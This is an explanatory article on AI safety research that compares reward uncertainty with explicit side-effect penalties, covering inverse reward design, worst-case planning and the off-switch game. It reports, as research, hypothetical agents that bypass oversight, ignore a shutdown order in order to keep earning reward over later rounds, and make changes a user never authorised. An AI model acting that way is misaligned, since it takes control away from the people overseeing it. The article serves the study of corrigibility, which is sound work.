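# Caution from reward uncertainty compared with explicit side-effect penalties

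## Side effects and two ways to make an agent cautious

Reinforcement learning is a branch of artificial intelligence in which a program, the agent, chooses actions to collect as much numerical reward as it can. A designer writes the reward function, the rule that turns events into numbers. Suppose the agent steers a robot across a room, and the designer subtracts one point for every step so that the robot will arrive quickly. A vase stands on the shortest route. Walking straight through takes six steps and breaks the vase, while walking round it takes eight. The direct route scores −6 and the detour −8, so the robot breaks the vase. The agent has maximised its reward correctly, but the reward function has no term for vases, so breaking one doesn't change the score.

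*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) gave an early general statement of the problem. An objective that covers only one aspect of a large environment implicitly gives the others no weight, so an agent may cause a major disruption for a tiny gain at its task (two steps, in the vase example). Two of the possible remedies the paper lists have since become separate lines of research. One makes the agent uncertain about what its designer wants and has it take that uncertainty into account when planning. The other penalizes the agent for changing the world.

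### Rewards, policies and values

Researchers usually describe the agent's situation as a Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of a set of states the world can be in, a set of actions, a transition function that gives the probability of each next state, and a reward function R(s, a) for taking action a in state s. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, and not on how the world got there. A policy π is the agent's rule for acting: for each state it gives an action, or a probability for each action. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later reward count for less. The value function adds all this up:

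$$V_R^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t R(s_t, a_t) \,\middle|\, s_0 = s, \pi\right]$$

The value $V_R^{\pi}(s)$ is the total discounted reward that an agent can expect if it starts in state s and follows policy π. The Q-value, $Q_R^{\pi}(s,a)$, is the same total if the agent takes action a first and follows π afterwards. Without the superscript, both refer to the best policy for R. The subscript identifies the reward function, since one policy can have very different values under different reward functions. Many papers also assume a no-op, an action that does nothing for one time step.

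The vase example has two reward functions. The proxy reward, which the designer wrote down, subtracts one point for each step. The true reward, which captures what the designer wants, might also subtract ten points for a broken vase, so the direct route would score −16 and the detour would still score −8. A side effect is a change to the world that is unnecessary for the task and lowers the true reward.

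Definitions of side effects vary in breadth. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, 2020) includes any undesired effect beyond the intended ones, even if it results from ignorance, such as when a self-driving car in Boston stopped for seagulls standing in the road because its software had no information that edging forward would startle them away. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) includes only side effects that would remain if the agent were given the optimal policy for the written reward. The broken vase meets this narrower definition because the plan that breaks it is already optimal. Preventing the damage an agent does by trial and error while learning is a different problem, known as safe exploration.

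### Why lists and bans fail

Writing the missing ten points into the reward function would save the vase, but it wouldn't stop the robot from shorting out an electrical socket or damaging the walls, two more of Amodei and colleagues' examples. The designer would have to think of each side effect in advance. Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019) point out in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* that these preferences are easy to forget because the room already satisfies them.

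An earlier version of this difficulty is the frame problem, which John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes raised in 1969. Anyone who describes an action formally must also specify everything the action leaves unchanged. Lindner and colleagues apply the idea to rewards by splitting a reward function into a task part and an environment part. A designer who builds an agent for a particular task can anticipate most of what bears on that task, but the environment part has to cover everything else that could happen.

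In practice, designers watch the agent, penalise whatever went wrong, and try again. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, object that this is tedious and misses every effect that the designer neither foresaw nor observed. Saisubramanian and colleagues describe a robot vacuum cleaner in South Korea that mistook a sleeping woman's hair for dust and locked onto it. The hazard became apparent only when the vacuums were used in homes where people lie on the floor.

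Current systems have the same problem. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested eleven language models on 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. Of the runs that achieved the user's goal, 12.8% also made a change that the user had not authorised, such as commenting on an internal ticket when the request was only to answer a customer. The figure falls to 4.1% without the deliberately ambiguous requests, for which any change made before asking for clarification counted as a violation. To score the runs, the benchmark's designers had to specify which changes the user had permitted in every task. That is feasible for 201 tasks and three tools, but an agent with general access to someone's accounts has no such list.

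A shorter rule would forbid anything that cannot be undone. This would protect the vase without naming it. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) gives the standard counterexample of an agent that must break eggs to make an omelette. If the agent must always be able to return to the starting state, it can never make the omelette, however high the reward.

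Replacing the ban with a bonus for staying able to return to the starting state helps only to a limited extent. Breaking the first egg makes that return permanently impossible, so the agent loses the whole bonus. After that, as Krakovna and colleagues note in the 2020 paper, breaking an egg and setting the kitchen on fire earn the same bonus, so the agent has no incentive to avoid the fire.

Irreversibility is also a poor guide to which side effects people mind. Saisubramanian and colleagues mention marks on a wall, which a coat of paint removes, and a car that splashes pedestrians by driving fast through puddles. The pedestrians will dry off, but they would still prefer that the car had slowed down.

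The vase differs from the eggs because the robot can avoid breaking the vase by taking two extra steps, but it can't make an omelette without breaking the eggs. A usable rule therefore has to weigh damage against the task, including kinds of damage that nobody listed.

### A distribution over rewards

The first remedy treats what the designer wrote, or did, or said, as evidence about the true reward. The agent starts with a hypothesis space, the set of reward functions to which it gives any probability at all, and a prior probability for each. Evidence E turns the prior into a reward posterior by Bayes' rule, P(R | E) ∝ P(E | R) P(R). The agent then picks the policy

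$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi}\; \rho_{R \sim P(R \mid E)}\left[V_R^{\pi}(s_0)\right]$$

where ρ is the planning rule. A policy has one value for each candidate reward function, and ρ boils these down to a single score. It could be the average, or it could be the lowest value in a sample from the posterior, which gives worst-case planning.

Suppose the posterior contains two candidate reward functions, one that ignores vases and one under which breaking a vase loses ten points. The direct route is worth −6 under the first and −16 under the second, while the detour is worth −8 under both. A worst-case planner takes the detour because its worst value is higher. The designer doesn't have to write a penalty for breaking vases, but does have to choose a hypothesis space that includes reward functions that depend on vases, because if every candidate ignores them, no evidence will make the robot take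 the detour.

Besides the hypothesis space, the designer must supply the term P(E | R), a model of how the evidence arose. It differs from one kind of evidence to another:

- In inverse reward design, which Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, introduced, the evidence is the proxy reward itself. The model assumes that the designer chose a proxy that works well in the setting the designer had in mind. If that setting contained no vases, the proxy's silence about vases carries no information.
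- Shah and colleagues take the state of the room as evidence. People have been walking about in it and the vases are still standing, so those people probably took care not to break them.
- Praise and blame look like the easiest evidence to read, since they resemble a reward already. But people praise a robot relative to what they expected of it, as *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) explains, and an agent that takes the praise at face value will draw the wrong conclusion.

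### A penalty for changing the world

The second remedy keeps a single reward function and alters it. Lindner and colleagues give a general form that covers most proposals; with the reward written as a function of state and action, it is

$$R'(s_t, a_t) = R(s_t, a_t) - \lambda \cdot d(s_{t+1}, b_{t+1})$$

Here R is the proxy reward, b is the baseline state against which the agent's effects are compared, and d measures how far the actual state deviates from b. The penalty weight λ sets how much this deviation counts. The agent maximises R′ by ordinary methods and needs no beliefs about any other reward function.

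Suppose d is a crude measure that charges one unit, once, for every object the agent breaks. With λ = 5, the direct route through the room scores −11 and the detour scores −8, so the robot takes the detour. An omelette worth 50 points that takes three eggs still yields 35, so the agent cooks it. The robot would break the vase if λ were below 2, and the omelette would not be worth making if λ were above about 16.7, but the range of workable values depends on the task. If the omelette took twenty-five eggs and still earned 50 points, no single λ would both save the vase and permit the cooking.

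The designer of a side-effect penalty has to choose a measure, a baseline and a weight, and each choice can cause problems. Amodei and colleagues observe that a naive distance between states may count a spinning fan as a constant environment or a constantly changing one, depending on how the designer represents it. Relative reachability and attainable utility preservation (AUP), the two best-known measures, are instead based on what the agent could still reach or achieve.

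The baseline might be the starting state, or the state that would have resulted if the agent had done nothing, though "nothing" needs to be defined for cases such as a robot holding a heavy box. Designers have mostly tuned the weight, λ, by hand. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026), which builds on AUP, replaces the fixed λ with one that adjusts during operation.

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), who present AUP in *Conservative Agency*, remark that one can loosely read λ as the designer's belief about how far the proxy might be wrong. On that reading, the impact penalty also contains a belief about the true reward, expressed through λ and a distance measure. The two remedies also share a premise. Amodei and colleagues argue that the world is already fairly good by human standards, so an arbitrary change is more likely to hurt than to help. They suggested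 building this premise into the agent's prior over rewards, whereas an impact penalty builds it into the objective.

The two camps disagree about what a designer can plausibly supply, and each seems to have a fair complaint about the other. Turner and colleagues avoid assuming that anyone can write down a reasonable set of candidate reward functions. Shah and colleagues reply, in effect, that an agent without such a set cannot tell good changes from bad ones, and that a penalty will also apply to effects people want.

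### Where the evidence comes from

Theorems give exact conditions under which a remedy protects the true reward, but their guarantees apply only when their assumptions hold. These assumptions may include a deterministic environment or a true reward that is in the hypothesis space.

Most experiments take place in gridworlds, two-dimensional grids on which the agent occupies one cell and moves to adjacent ones (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017). The environments in their paper, *AI Safety Gridworlds*, have a visible reward and a hidden performance function, which correspond to the proxy and the true reward. *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (2022) notes that gridworlds are small enough for experimenters to write down the hidden rewards explicitly and compute optimal Q-values. Leike and colleagues regard their environments as minimal checks, since a method that fails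 in them is unlikely to be safe in harder settings. Passing is much weaker evidence about whether a method is safe in those settings.

SafeLife, from *SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019), is a larger test bed with automatically generated levels. Its cells follow the rules of Conway's Game of Life, in which a cell's survival depends on how many living neighbours it has, so a small disturbance can spread a long way. The agent earns reward for building or removing certain patterns and receives a separate safety score for the damage it does to other patterns. Wainwright and Eckersley insist that no training penalty may single out the cells that the safety score counts, since an agent trained that way would only have learned to do well on that score.

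In robot and user studies, the evidence comes from people rather than simulations. This matters most for reward uncertainty, because real designers may not err in the way P(E | R) assumes, whereas simulated designers often do.

Both remedies have looser analogues in language-model training. Developers often train a language model against a learned reward model, a proxy for human judgement. They can train several reward models and treat them as an approximate sample from a reward posterior. A KL penalty reduces the model's reward for drifting from its reference policy, the model as it was before reinforcement learning. Like any impact penalty, it has a baseline and a weight, but it measures change in the model's behaviour rather than in the world.

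## Why averaging over possible rewards does not by itself produce caution

The obvious way to use a reward posterior is to average over it and pick the policy with the highest expected value. If the agent can't learn anything more about the true reward before it acts, it then behaves exactly like an agent that is certain of one reward function, the mean of the posterior. Averaging therefore doesn't by itself make the agent careful, even though the average includes every way of upsetting the designer.

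### Why the spread drops out

For a policy π, let $d^{\pi}(s,a)$ be the expected number of times the agent takes action a in state s, with later times discounted by γ. The value of the policy is these counts multiplied by the rewards:

$$V_R^{\pi}(s_0) = \sum_{s,a} d^{\pi}(s,a)\, R(s,a)$$

The counts depend on the policy and on how the world works, but they don't depend on which reward function is true. Averaging over the posterior therefore affects only R:

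$$\mathbb{E}_R\left[V_R^{\pi}(s_0)\right] = \sum_{s,a} d^{\pi}(s,a)\, \mathbb{E}[R(s,a)] = V_{\bar R}^{\pi}(s_0), \qquad \bar R = \mathbb{E}[R]$$

The two sides are equal for every policy, so the same policy maximizes both. The posterior's variance and worst case do not affect the choice.

Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used the same linearity to save computation. The agent can solve one ordinary decision problem for the mean reward instead of searching for a policy that does well across a whole distribution of rewards. Minimising expected regret, the shortfall from the best return possible under each candidate reward, doesn't produce caution either, because the policy with the least expected regret is also the best policy for the mean reward, as *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes in a proof.

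Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge in the appendix to *Inverse Reward Design* that maximising expected reward would "ignore the reward uncertainty we have worked so hard to achieve". In their test world, the robot meets lava, which was absent from the map the designer wrote the proxy reward for, so the posterior over lava's reward is the same as the prior. If that prior is symmetric about zero, lava has a mean reward of zero, and a robot that maximises expected reward will walk through it whenever that route is shorter. The paper uses worst-case planning instead.

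The proof depends on the counts being the same whichever reward function is true. That stops holding if the agent can pick up evidence about R along the way and respond to it. The counts then vary with R, and the expected value gains a term:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[V\right] = \sum_{s,a} \mathbb{E}[d(s,a)]\, \bar R(s,a) + \sum_{s,a} \mathrm{Cov}\big(d(s,a), R(s,a)\big)$$

The covariance is positive when the agent does more of what turns out to be good and less of what turns out to be bad. It shrinks if the evidence comes late. *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* proves that, as the time of correction goes to infinity, the agent can do no better than maximise the mean reward.

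### Three reasons to avoid a rug

Suppose a robot can gain a reward of 0.4 by crossing a rug that its designer never mentioned, or take a detour for a reward of 0. With probability p, the true reward function subtracts 10 for crossing the rug, and otherwise crossing is harmless. The expected reward for crossing is 0.4 − 10p, so a robot that averages over the possible rewards crosses whenever p is below 0.04. For example, it crosses at p = 0.02, where it expects to gain 0.2, but takes the detour at p = 0.1, where it would expect to lose 0.6 by crossing.

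The robot that crosses at p = 0.02 is uncertain about the reward, and its posterior includes a serious loss. It would behave the same way if crossing the rug brought a guaranteed loss of 0.2, or a one in 50,000 chance of losing 10,000, because the expected loss is the same in all three cases. If a robot does avoid the rug, its caution must therefore come from something other than the uncertainty itself.

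The mean may already be unfavourable, as it is at p = 0.1. The posterior is useful here because the robot uses it to calculate an expected penalty of 1, but a designer who wrote "minus 1 for crossing the rug" would get the same detour. This caution depends on the quality of the prior and the evidence behind it. A prior built on Amodei and colleagues' premise about arbitrary changes would produce such caution.

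Risk aversion can also keep the robot off the rug. At p = 0.02, the value of crossing has a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 1.4. A robot that subtracts a fifth of the standard deviation from the mean gives crossing a score of −0.08 and takes the detour. The same robot would accept a guaranteed charge of 0.2, because a guaranteed charge adds no spread. Worst-case planning is a more extreme version, in which the robot avoids the rug if any reward function in its sample includes a charge for crossing it.

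The robot may also be able to wait until someone tells it whether crossing the rug is harmless. Suppose waiting lowers its reward by 0.1. At p = 0.02, there is a 98% chance it will hear that the rug is harmless and cross; otherwise it will take the detour. Waiting is then worth 0.98 × 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.292, which is more than the 0.2 from crossing at once. If waiting lowers its reward by 0.3 instead, waiting is worth only 0.092, and the robot crosses without asking.

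| Probability that crossing costs 10 | Cross at once | Detour | Wait, at a cost of 0.1 | Wait, at a cost of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.292 | 0.092 |
| 0.1 | −0.6 | 0 | 0.26 | 0.06 |

The break-even cost at p = 0.02 is 0.192. That is the 2% chance that the answer changes what the robot does, multiplied by the 9.6 it saves by not crossing.

At p = 0.1, the chance to learn makes the robot less cautious. Without an answer it always takes the detour, while with one it crosses nine times out of ten. The designer would presumably want this. Learning improves the robot's choices, but it does not always make them more cautious.

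How the robot learns also matters. Suppose nobody is available to ask, the robot has to make the trip twice, and it can learn whether crossing the rug does harm only by crossing it. At p = 0.05, a single crossing has an expected loss of 0.1, so for one trip the robot would take the detour. Over two trips, a first crossing also gives a 95% chance of saving another 0.4 on the second, for a total expected gain of 0.28. The robot therefore crosses on the first trip. The prospect of learning makes it less careful because it has to risk the side effect to learn.

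### The off-switch game

The best-known result about caution from learning concerns whether a robot will let a person switch it off. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, give the robot three options. It can carry out an action directly and bypass human oversight. It can propose the action and wait, so that a person can either allow it or switch the robot off. Or it can switch itself off. The action is worth U to the person, and switching off is worth 0. The robot wants whatever is best for the person but has only a probability distribution over U. Its incentive to wait, compared with the better of its other two options, is

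$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}\left[\pi^H(U)\, U\right] - \max\{\mathbb{E}[U], 0\}$$

where $\pi^H(U)$ is the probability that the person allows an action worth U. A rational person allows it exactly when U is at least zero, and the incentive becomes

$$\Delta = \min\big\{\mathbb{E}[U \mid U>0]\Pr(U>0),\;\; \mathbb{E}[-U \mid U<0]\Pr(U<0)\big\}$$

Neither term can be negative, so waiting is never worse than the alternatives. It is strictly better if the robot gives some probability to the action being good and some to its being bad. The rug example fits the formula if waiting loses no reward. At p = 0.02 the terms are 0.98 × 0.4 = 0.392 and 0.02 × 9.6 = 0.192, and the smaller one is the break-even loss from waiting found above.

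Greater confidence that an action is good weakens the incentive to ask first but doesn't remove it. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) illustrates this with an example from Stuart Russell, one of the off-switch game's inventors, in which an assistant is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. If her benefit is equally likely to be anywhere from −40 to 60, booking outright has an expected value of 10 and asking first has an expected value of 18. If the range is −10 to 90, the expected values are 40 and 40.5.

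The person's decision has to depend on U. If the robot regards the off switch as a random event, like lightning hitting the power supply, waiting only adds a chance of losing a good action or of carrying out a bad one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also consider people who are partly reliable. A driverless car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool should not offer the toddler an off switch. When the robot's belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², they show that

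$$\Delta = \sigma^2\, \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{d\pi^H}{dU}\right] - |\mu| \Pr(C)$$

Here C is the event that the person overrules the robot's best guess, and the derivative measures how much more readily the person allows an action as it gets better. The variance had no effect on an agent that could only average, but now it favours waiting, though only to the extent that the person's choices respond to U. If they don't respond at all, the first term is zero however uncertain the robot is. This analysis assumes a normal distribution for convenience. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends it to any belief and any pattern of human error, and finds that the robot's choice depends on just five statistics.

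Making the robot more uncertain than the evidence warrants strengthens its incentive to wait but can make it less useful. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this in a version of the game where the robot gets a noisy reading of what the person wants. The robot was most useful when the variance of its beliefs matched that of the correct posterior. Beyond that point, more uncertainty made it less useful, and its usefulness fell faster when it had more actions to choose from.

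### What deference depends on

In the off-switch game, the robot loses nothing by asking, there is only one round, and the person knows whether the action is good. Changing any of these assumptions can remove the robot's reason to wait.

Real supervision takes time and attention. *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* describes a household assistant that asks for permission before picking up each mug. (CIRL is the framework behind the off-switch game, and corrigibility is a robot's willingness to accept correction.) Nobody would keep such a robot, and one that accounts for the burden of asking will sometimes act on an uncertain reward without checking, as the robot on the rug does when waiting lowers its reward by 0.3. Competition can also discourage waiting. Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, ask whether agents still defer when there are several of them. If each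 expects the other to act without consulting anyone, waiting may put it at a disadvantage, so two systems that would each defer on their own can both go ahead.

More rounds cause a different problem. In an example from *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile*, the robot has 100 rounds and two possible actions, one worth −1 and the other worth 1. It proposes the bad one and the person tells it to shut down. Shutting down would forfeit the other 99 rounds, so the robot idles for a moment and then proposes the good action. It disobeys the shutdown order without taking the action the person objected to. Giving the person a third reply, "wait", restores obedience in this example, because the person can then reject one action without ending the game.

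People also give misleading answers. In Neth's hotel example, where the value lies between −10 and 90, the assistant does better to book without asking once the probability that Alice's reply is wrong passes about 1.2%. The threshold is so low because the assistant is already 90% sure that it should book and a bad booking loses little. The rug example is much less sensitive to wrong answers. With free waiting and p at 0.02, asking remains worthwhile until about 33% of answers are wrong, since a mistaken crossing loses 9.6 and a mistaken detour only 0.4. Deference is therefore more robust where a mistake would be very harmful, provided the robot's posterior reflects that harm. Neth's deeper objection is that the off-switch game was meant to spare designers from specifying the right reward, but with fallible answers the outcome depends on the prior, which may be just as hard to specify.

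Even a perfectly rational person may lack information that the machine has. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) describes an assistant that has code for deleting a user's files. Only the user knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the assistant knows whether the code is legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely. Legacy code is worth 3 on version 1.0 and −1 on version 2.0, while modern code is worth −5 on version 1.0 and 5 on version 2.0. If the assistant always asks, the user's best reply is to refuse on version 1.0 and agree on version 2.0, for an average of 1. If the assistant runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code, the average rises to 7/4. Although the assistant and the user want the same thing, the best joint plan has the assistant act without asking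 half the time.

Garber and colleagues also prove that an assistant never needs to defer if it observes everything the human observes. Giving the human more information can even make the assistant defer less often in the best joint plan. This matters for side effects because a capable system may often know more than its supervisor about what an action will do, even if it knows less about what the supervisor wants.

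A designer who adds risk aversion to make a robot safer may weaken its reason to ask. The argument for waiting is a version of a theorem by the statistician I. J. Good, who showed in 1967 that free information never lowers the expected utility of an agent that maximises expected utility and is certain to update its beliefs correctly. Neth points out that some agents that give extra weight to bad outcomes will turn down free information, because they also give extra weight to the risk that it misleads them.

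### The claim that uncertainty makes agents careful

Russell has made the strongest public case for uncertainty. In a New York Times article, Russell (2019) wrote that uncertainty about objectives implies that "no matter how intelligent they become, machines will always defer to humans". Quanta Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Will Do What We Ask. That's a Problem* (2020) reports the view a little differently, saying that AI systems are kept safe by uncertainty about our preferences together with the need to look to us for guidance. The need for guidance is an important addition because a robot that is uncertain about the rug and has nobody to ask crosses it at p = 0.02.

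Russell's more technical account, *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, includes the same condition. It grants that unresolvable uncertainty can be averaged over, leaving an ordinary problem with a definite objective. But it says this step is invalid when more evidence about the objective may arrive, and that the main difference from standard AI is the flow of information about preferences while the machine is running. The paper on the off-switch game makes the same concession in its introduction. The defenders of reward uncertainty therefore recognize this equivalence, and their argument is about agents that can still learn, a condition the shorter slogan omits.

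The claim that uncertainty always makes a robot defer is harder to defend, because deference can easily end when waiting has a downside or the person's answer is misleading. The claim that uncertainty is necessary for deference, but not sufficient, holds up better. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) models a robot that learns a person's tastes from comparisons, such as which of two amounts of butter makes the better risotto, when the person sometimes chooses wrongly. It concludes that the robot will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain about what the person wants. A robot that is sure has no reason to accept a correction from someone who might be mistaken.

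The amount and kind of uncertainty also matter. Anca Dragan, a co-author of both the off-switch game and inverse reward design, described to Skeptic the power of "appropriate uncertainty" about the objective. But that uncertainty may not last, since each answer the robot receives reduces it. This is harmless if the robot has converged on the true reward. If a design error has made it confident of something false, it will stop accepting correction when correction is most needed. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) therefore calls for systems that accept redirection even when their code contains mistakes.

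Russell also claims, in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, that a robot will generally act in a "minimally invasive" way to avoid changing things whose value it doesn't know. He cites Shah and colleagues' study of what unbroken vases reveal about people's preferences. Seeing unbroken vases lowers the robot's mean reward for breaking them, so it would avoid doing so even if it could never learn anything more. If the robot had no such evidence, and its prior made breaking a vase as likely to be welcome as unwelcome, the mean would be zero. It would then break the vase to save two steps, unless it was averse to risk or could ask someone first.

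## How an agent plans for the worst case over a reward posterior

Inverse reward design (IRD) treats the proxy reward as evidence about the true reward. The resulting posterior represents the agent's uncertainty, and the planning rule determines how much that uncertainty affects its behaviour.

### From a proxy to a posterior

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe a trajectory ξ, the sequence of states a robot passes through, by a list of features φ(ξ), such as how many cells of grass, dirt and lava it crosses. A reward function is a list of weights w, one for each feature, and a trajectory earns

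$$r(\xi; w) = w^{\top}\phi(\xi)$$

The designer writes proxy weights $\tilde w$ with a training setting $\tilde M$ in mind. IRD assumes that the designer is more likely to write a proxy if it leads to behaviour with a high true reward in that setting. To turn this into a formula, let $\tilde\phi(\tilde w)$ be the average features of the trajectories that the robot follows in training when it pursues $\tilde w$. The model has the robot pick each trajectory with probability proportional to $\exp(\tilde w^{\top}\phi(\xi))$, so it usually chooses good ones but sometimes slips. If the true weights are w*, the probability of the proxy is

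$$P(\tilde w \mid w^*, \tilde M) \propto \exp\left(\beta\, w^{*\top}\tilde\phi(\tilde w)\right)$$

The number β is the designer's rationality. At β = 0 the designer writes proxies at random and the robot learns nothing from them, while a designer with a very high β almost always writes one of the best available. Bayes' rule then gives the posterior:

$$P(w \mid \tilde w, \tilde M) \propto \frac{\exp\left(\beta\, w^{\top}\tilde\phi(\tilde w)\right)}{\tilde Z(w)}\,P(w), \qquad \tilde Z(w) = \int \exp\left(\beta\, w^{\top}\tilde\phi(w')\right)dw'$$

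The normalising constant $\tilde Z(w)$ sums the same quantity over every proxy w′ the designer could have written. The robot can't leave it out, because it depends on the candidate w. Without it, a candidate that gave high reward to every trajectory would look well supported, although it gives the designer no reason to prefer this proxy to any other.

Suppose the training setting has two routes, one over four cells of dirt and one over two cells of grass. Half of the possible proxies send the robot over dirt and half over grass, and the designer's proxy sends it over dirt. One candidate reward function gives −1 per dirt cell and −3 per grass cell, so the routes score −4 and −6. At β = 1, the probability that a designer with those preferences would write a proxy that sends the robot over dirt is 0.88. A second candidate gives −1 for either kind of cell, so the routes score −4 and −2, and the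 probability falls to 0.12. The likelihood ratio is therefore about 7 to 1 in favour of the first candidate, and at β = 2 it is about 55 to 1.

Neither route crosses lava, so the weight on lava is multiplied by zero in the numerator and in every term of $\tilde Z(w)$, and its posterior is the same as its prior. Similarly, if two sensors always agreed in training, only the sum of their weights affects the calculation, so the robot can't tell which sensor the designer cared about.

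The normalising constant is hard to compute because there may be infinitely many possible proxies, and the robot must solve a planning problem for each one to find out what behaviour it would produce. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues try two approximations. One draws a finite sample of proxies, solves those planning problems and replaces the integral with a sum. They found that it helped to add the behaviour that the candidate w would itself produce. The other integrates over trajectories instead of proxies:

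$$\hat P(w \mid \tilde w) \propto \frac{\exp\left(\beta\, w^{\top}\tilde\phi(\tilde w)\right)}{\left(\int \exp\left(w^{\top}\phi(\xi)\right)d\xi\right)^{\beta}}\,P(w)$$

This is the formula used in inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from demonstrations. Here, β acts as the number of demonstrations. The robot works out how it would behave in training under the proxy, then infers the reward as if the designer had demonstrated that behaviour β times. The better the robot assumes the designer is at writing rewards, the larger β is.

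In the model, a designer's mistakes are independent and random. Real designers may well forget the same sort of thing every time, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues leave such systematic errors to later work.

### One minimum per trajectory or one per step

To plan, the robot draws a set of weights $w_1, \dots, w_N$ from the posterior. It can score each trajectory by the single sampled reward function that is worst for the trajectory as a whole:

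$$\xi^* = \arg\max_{\xi}\; \min_i\; w_i^{\top}\phi(\xi)$$

Or it can take the worst sample separately at every time step:

$$\xi^* = \arg\max_{\xi}\; \sum_t \min_i\; w_i^{\top}\phi(s_t)$$

Suppose a robot has two sampled reward functions and faces two unfamiliar terrains, X and Y. One sample assigns −5 to X and +1 to Y, and the other assigns +1 to X and −5 to Y. A route that crosses one cell of each scores −4 under both samples, so its worst trajectory score is −4. If the robot instead takes the minimum at each step, it scores each cell at −5, for a total of −10. If a detour scores −4.5, the robot crosses X and Y under the trajectory rule but takes the detour under the per-step rule.

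Neither sample gives a score of −10. The per-step rule plans against a reward function that assigns −5 to each terrain, which may be very unlikely under the posterior or even impossible. In *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, Regan and Boutilier (2012) object that, in their setting, choosing the reward independently at each stage gives the imagined adversary too much power.

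The per-step rule is much easier to compute, though. The minimum over samples is a single number for each state, so the robot has an ordinary reward function and can use any ordinary planner. This reward function equals the posterior mean minus a penalty equal to the gap between the mean and the worst sample. The trajectory rule doesn't break down into rewards for individual states, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest solving it with linear programming.

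In an internal comparison before their main experiment, they found that the choice between the two rules made the biggest difference, and that the per-step rule was substantially more robust. They attribute this to having only a sample of the posterior. The per-step rule needs one sampled reward function that is bad for X and one that is bad for Y, while the trajectory rule needs a single sample that is bad for both. If each terrain is independently bad in 10% of the posterior, a set of 50 samples will satisfy the per-step rule about 99% of the time, but the trajectory rule only about 39% of the time. So the per-step rule's extra pessimism partly makes up for a poor approximation of the posterior, and might be less useful to a robot with a better one.

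The number of samples also affects how cautious the robot is. In the rug example, crossing had a 2% chance of doing serious harm. A worst-case planner that draws ten reward functions has an 18% chance of including one that penalises the crossing. If it draws a hundred, the chance rises to 87%, even though the robot's beliefs are the same.

### Why the minimum needs a zero point

The zero of a reward function is arbitrary, since adding 10 to the value of every plan doesn't change which plan is best. An agent that averages over reward functions can ignore this, because shifting their zeros changes every plan's average by the same amount. But if the agent takes the minimum instead, shifting the sampled reward functions by different amounts can change which one gives a plan its lowest value.

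Suppose plan A is worth 10 under one sampled reward function and 3 under another, while plan B is worth 2 and 4. A's worst value is 3 and B's is 2, so the robot picks A. If the robot instead measures each plan's value relative to B, then A is worth 8 and −1 and B is worth 0 under both reward functions, so it picks B. The preferences within each reward function haven't changed, and A is still better by 3.5 on average. Whichever plan is used as the baseline will win unless another plan beats it under every sampled reward function.

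The designer therefore has to choose a reference point, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried three. Setting the starting state to zero under every sample makes the robot inclined to stay where it is when the samples disagree about everything else. Using the average features from training, $\tilde\phi$, makes it try to reproduce the mix of terrain it would have met there. The remaining option subtracts

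$$c_i = \log \int \exp\left(w_i^{\top}\phi(\xi)\right)d\xi$$

from the score under sample i. This compares a trajectory with the others available under the same reward function, so that a sample which makes everything look bad doesn't dominate the minimum.

Training features did best. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suspect this is because their test maps closely resembled the training maps, so the robot could usually find a route with a familiar mix of terrain. They expect the best choice to depend on the situation. Their comparison is a reasonable way to pick a planner for one experiment, but weak evidence for a general rule. Choosing the baseline for an impact penalty is a similar problem, and the starting state is an obvious candidate there too.

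Regan and Boutilier use minimax regret, which takes the best plan under each reward function as the reference point and picks the plan whose largest shortfall from it is smallest. In the example, A falls short by at most 1 and B by at most 8, so the robot picks A regardless of where the zeros are. If the true reward is among those considered, no other plan can beat the chosen one by more than the maximum regret. The exact method takes a lot of computation because it repeatedly solves an integer program with a variable for every combination of state and action, although they found that a faster approximation usually came close.

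### Taking the probability of harm into account

A minimum takes no account of how probable the worst reward function is. Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, argue that this makes agents too conservative, and give the example of a self-driving car that never merges onto a busy highway. Their method, BROIL, uses conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average result in the worst few percent of cases. If X is the value of a plan under a reward function drawn from the posterior, then

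$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha[X] = \max_{\sigma}\left(\sigma - \frac{1}{1-\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\max(\sigma - X, 0)\right]\right)$$

With α = 0.95, this is the average over the worst 5% of the posterior, and σ is the cut-off for that 5%. BROIL maximises a mixture of the mean and the tail:

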